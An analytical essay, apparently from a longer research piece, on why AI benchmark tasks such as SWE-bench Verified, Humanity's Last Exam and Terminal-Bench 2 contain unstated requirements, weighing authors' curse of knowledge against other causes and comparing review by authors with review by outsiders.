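In Keysar and Henly's second experiment, 37 people were told what each speaker meant and then listened to recordings. They estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true 61%, so knowing the intended meaning did not make them overconfident. Keysar attributes speakers' overconfidence to the effort of speaking and to awareness of their own pauses and stresses. By this account, a reviewer who has read the reference solution can still judge the task statement better than its author.

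In Newton's study, observers who knew the song's title overestimated how well listeners would recognise it. Participants made a similar mistake in an earlier experiment by Keysar, which Read the Sequences summarises. In the experiment, a man named Mark leaves a message telling June, who recommended a restaurant, that dinner was "marvelous". Of the participants who knew that Mark had eaten badly, 59% thought June would hear sarcasm, compared with 3% of those who knew he had eaten well. June received the same message in both cases and knew nothing about the meal. These participants were judging somebody else's words, so they resemble a reviewer more than an author.

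There is little evidence from benchmarks, but it supports the same conclusion. The language model that looked for underspecified SWE-bench issues found more of the human-flagged ones when it read the issue alone than when it also saw the solution and tests.

However, a reviewer who never sees the tests can't find requirements that appear only there. Experts had approved the BIXBench question whose reference program removes two samples, and the language models caught the omission by comparing the question with the program. A reviewer can get both benefits by first listing what a solution must do, using only the statement, and then checking the tests for anything not on the list.

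The choice of reviewer may matter as much as the order. UChicago News' *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds* reports that speakers overestimated how well their spouses understood them, and that students did the same with friends. An author who asks a close colleague to check a task may be relying on shared knowledge that most solvers don't have.

### Other explanations, set by set

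Several simpler causes could also produce underspecified tasks that pass review. Perhaps nobody wrote the task as a test item. Reviewers may have had too little time or instructions that didn't cover the problem. The rules may have rewarded authors for questions that models fail. The models of the day may have been too weak to reach the defect. Different audited sets support different explanations.

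| Set | Explanation that its evidence best supports |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Annotators each settled on one answer, working from one supplied page |
| ImageNet | Narrow instructions: workers confirmed one label at a time |
| MMLU | Compilers copied questions without their context, and some writers assumed a shared background |
| SWE-bench, SWE-Gym | Nobody wrote the tasks as test items, and the automatic checks don't detect missing requirements |
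| SWE-bench Verified | Reviewers overlooked gaps despite reasonable time, possibly because they knew the solution |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Rewards for questions that models fail, followed by very short reviews |
| Terminal-Bench 2, BIXBench | Specialists took their own knowledge for granted |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Weak agents failed before they reached the defect |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Writers who had the tests in front of them still left out details |

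An author's failure to notice gaps explains very little about the original SWE-bench, because the people who reported the issues rarely knew what the tests would check. The builders used programs to select the tasks, so the 68.3% that OpenAI discarded in 2024 mostly reflects what automatic selection lets through. The same is true of the 55% of SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues found unfair.

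SWE-bench Verified suggests that lack of time isn't the only reason reviewers overlook missing requirements. Three human reviewers together spent well over an hour on an average task, yet OpenAI later found serious flaws in at least 82 of the tasks they had cleared. In the later review, at least six engineers examined each task, and they knew that a strong model had trouble with it. It's unclear how much the extra attention helped and how much that hint did.

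Unconscious disambiguation also explains only part of what the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified missed. Nothing in the wording of sympy-18199 pointed to the other two bugs that its tests covered, and under no interpretation of the pylint-4551 issue could a solver infer that a function had to be called get_annotation. The test file imports that name, so anyone who compared the issue with the tests line by line would have noticed that the issue doesn't mention it. The reviewers may have skipped that comparison, or seen the name in the reference solution and stopped thinking of it as something a solver would have to know.

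Humanity's Last Exam gives more direct evidence about authors, because contributors wrote its questions as test items and human reviewers approved them. But its defects also have other likely causes, since contributors could win prizes for questions that models failed and reviewers spent only a few minutes on each one. In mathematics, biology and medicine, wrong answers far outnumbered faulty questions. People can answer a clear question wrongly, so most of these defects are not failures to notice a second meaning. The physics questions and the large uncertain group are better candidates for unconscious disambiguation, although nobody has established how many are ambiguous.

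Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam may even have learned the wrong lesson from its submission system. *Lifting the curse of knowing* describes feedback on how others understood a message as improving people's ability to take another person's perspective. The exam's contributors received feedback in the form of the models' answers. But when a model interpreted a question differently from its author, the website recorded a success, so a sign of ambiguity looked to the author like proof of difficulty.

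The clearest examples of an author's blind spot come from Terminal-Bench 2. In the Windows 3.11 task, the test checks for a control channel at one exact location that isn't given in the task statement. The people who prepared the task had to choose that location and write it into the test, and neither a difficulty filter nor a copying error explains why it is missing from the statement. This fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that specialists are especially prone to such gaps, but an author in a hurry could have made the same omission.

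SWE-Bench Pro shows that clear instructions are not enough either. Its writers were supposed to state what the tests checked, and they had the tests and the reference solution available, but Scale AI later found unstated requirements in 141 of the 731 tasks. Few of these look like ordinary ambiguity. The writer of the Vuls task had to notice that an expected value of "Sample" implied a rule about removing ".app", and then remember that a solver wouldn't know the rule. Even an unbiased writer has many chances to miss such a detail when the list of requirements is long.

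Some missing requirements were found only after models improved, but the weakness of earlier models doesn't explain why the tasks were underspecified in the first place. A careful reader could have spotted the unclear questions in CORE-Bench Hard before agents could reliably run the papers' code. OpenAI's reviewers flagged more than a third of the SWE-bench issues as underspecified in 2024, when GPT-4o solved only 16% of the tasks.

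### Authors against independent readers

None of these audits had authors and independent readers search the same unpublished tasks for gaps without seeing each other's findings. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether authors are worse at finding gaps, or by how much.

Two pairs of audits allow a rough comparison between a benchmark's makers and outsiders. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam reported fewer problems in its biology and chemistry questions than FutureHouse did, but the two used different definitions. In SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI found nearly as many unfair tasks as OpenAI. The makers of a benchmark can evidently find most of its faults on a second look. But by then Scale AI had new engineers, automatic audits, models' failed attempts and OpenAI's published criticism to help it.

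In requirements engineering, *Interview Review* (Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) examined how a later review can detect ambiguities in interviews where an analyst questions a customer about a planned system. Noticing an ambiguity during the interview is useful because it prompts the analyst to ask another question, which may bring out something the customer knew but had not mentioned. A benchmark builder could apply this by having a task's author and a stranger each list the questions a solver might ask, then comparing both lists with the hidden tests.

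### In favour of authors' own review

The audits count only the gaps that authors failed to remove, so they can't measure how often authors notice one. Suppose one group drafts 1,000 tasks, 400 of them with a missing requirement, and repairs 300 of those on rereading. Another group drafts 1,000 tasks, 100 of them with a missing requirement, and never rereads them. Both publish 100 faulty tasks, so an auditor would report a 10% fault rate for each, even though the first group caught three quarters of its mistakes and the second caught none. A researcher would need the drafts to tell the two groups apart, which authors rarely publish.

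Outsiders also raise many false alarms. When Wang and colleagues compared their auditor's findings with lists of known defects, 58% of the findings strictly matched a listed defect in Terminal-Bench 2, 50% in BIXBench and 41% in ScienceAgentBench. These percentages understate the auditor's accuracy wherever the lists are incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 11 further findings about Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers had not repaired, and fully confirmed 73% of them, but the rest did not fully hold up. Scale AI's engineers left 43 of 200 flagged tasks unchanged, and OpenAI expected its own 2024 filter to discard sound tasks.

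Some disagreements about whether a task statement is clear have no correct resolution. OpenAI's reviewers and the researchers who applied the same rubric to SWE-Gym both fell short of the usual standard of agreement. If experts can't agree on what a competent reader should infer, an author who judged a statement clear may not have overlooked anything. Adding every detail that some reviewer asks for would also turn many statements into instructions for copying the reference solution.

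These arguments support consulting authors about a suspected gap more strongly than they support relying on authors to find it. Knowing the intended meaning makes it harder to notice other meanings, though it helps in choosing between them once they have been found. For example, an outsider can see that a question about speculative decoding might concern either the algorithm or a real machine, but only the question's author knows which was meant.
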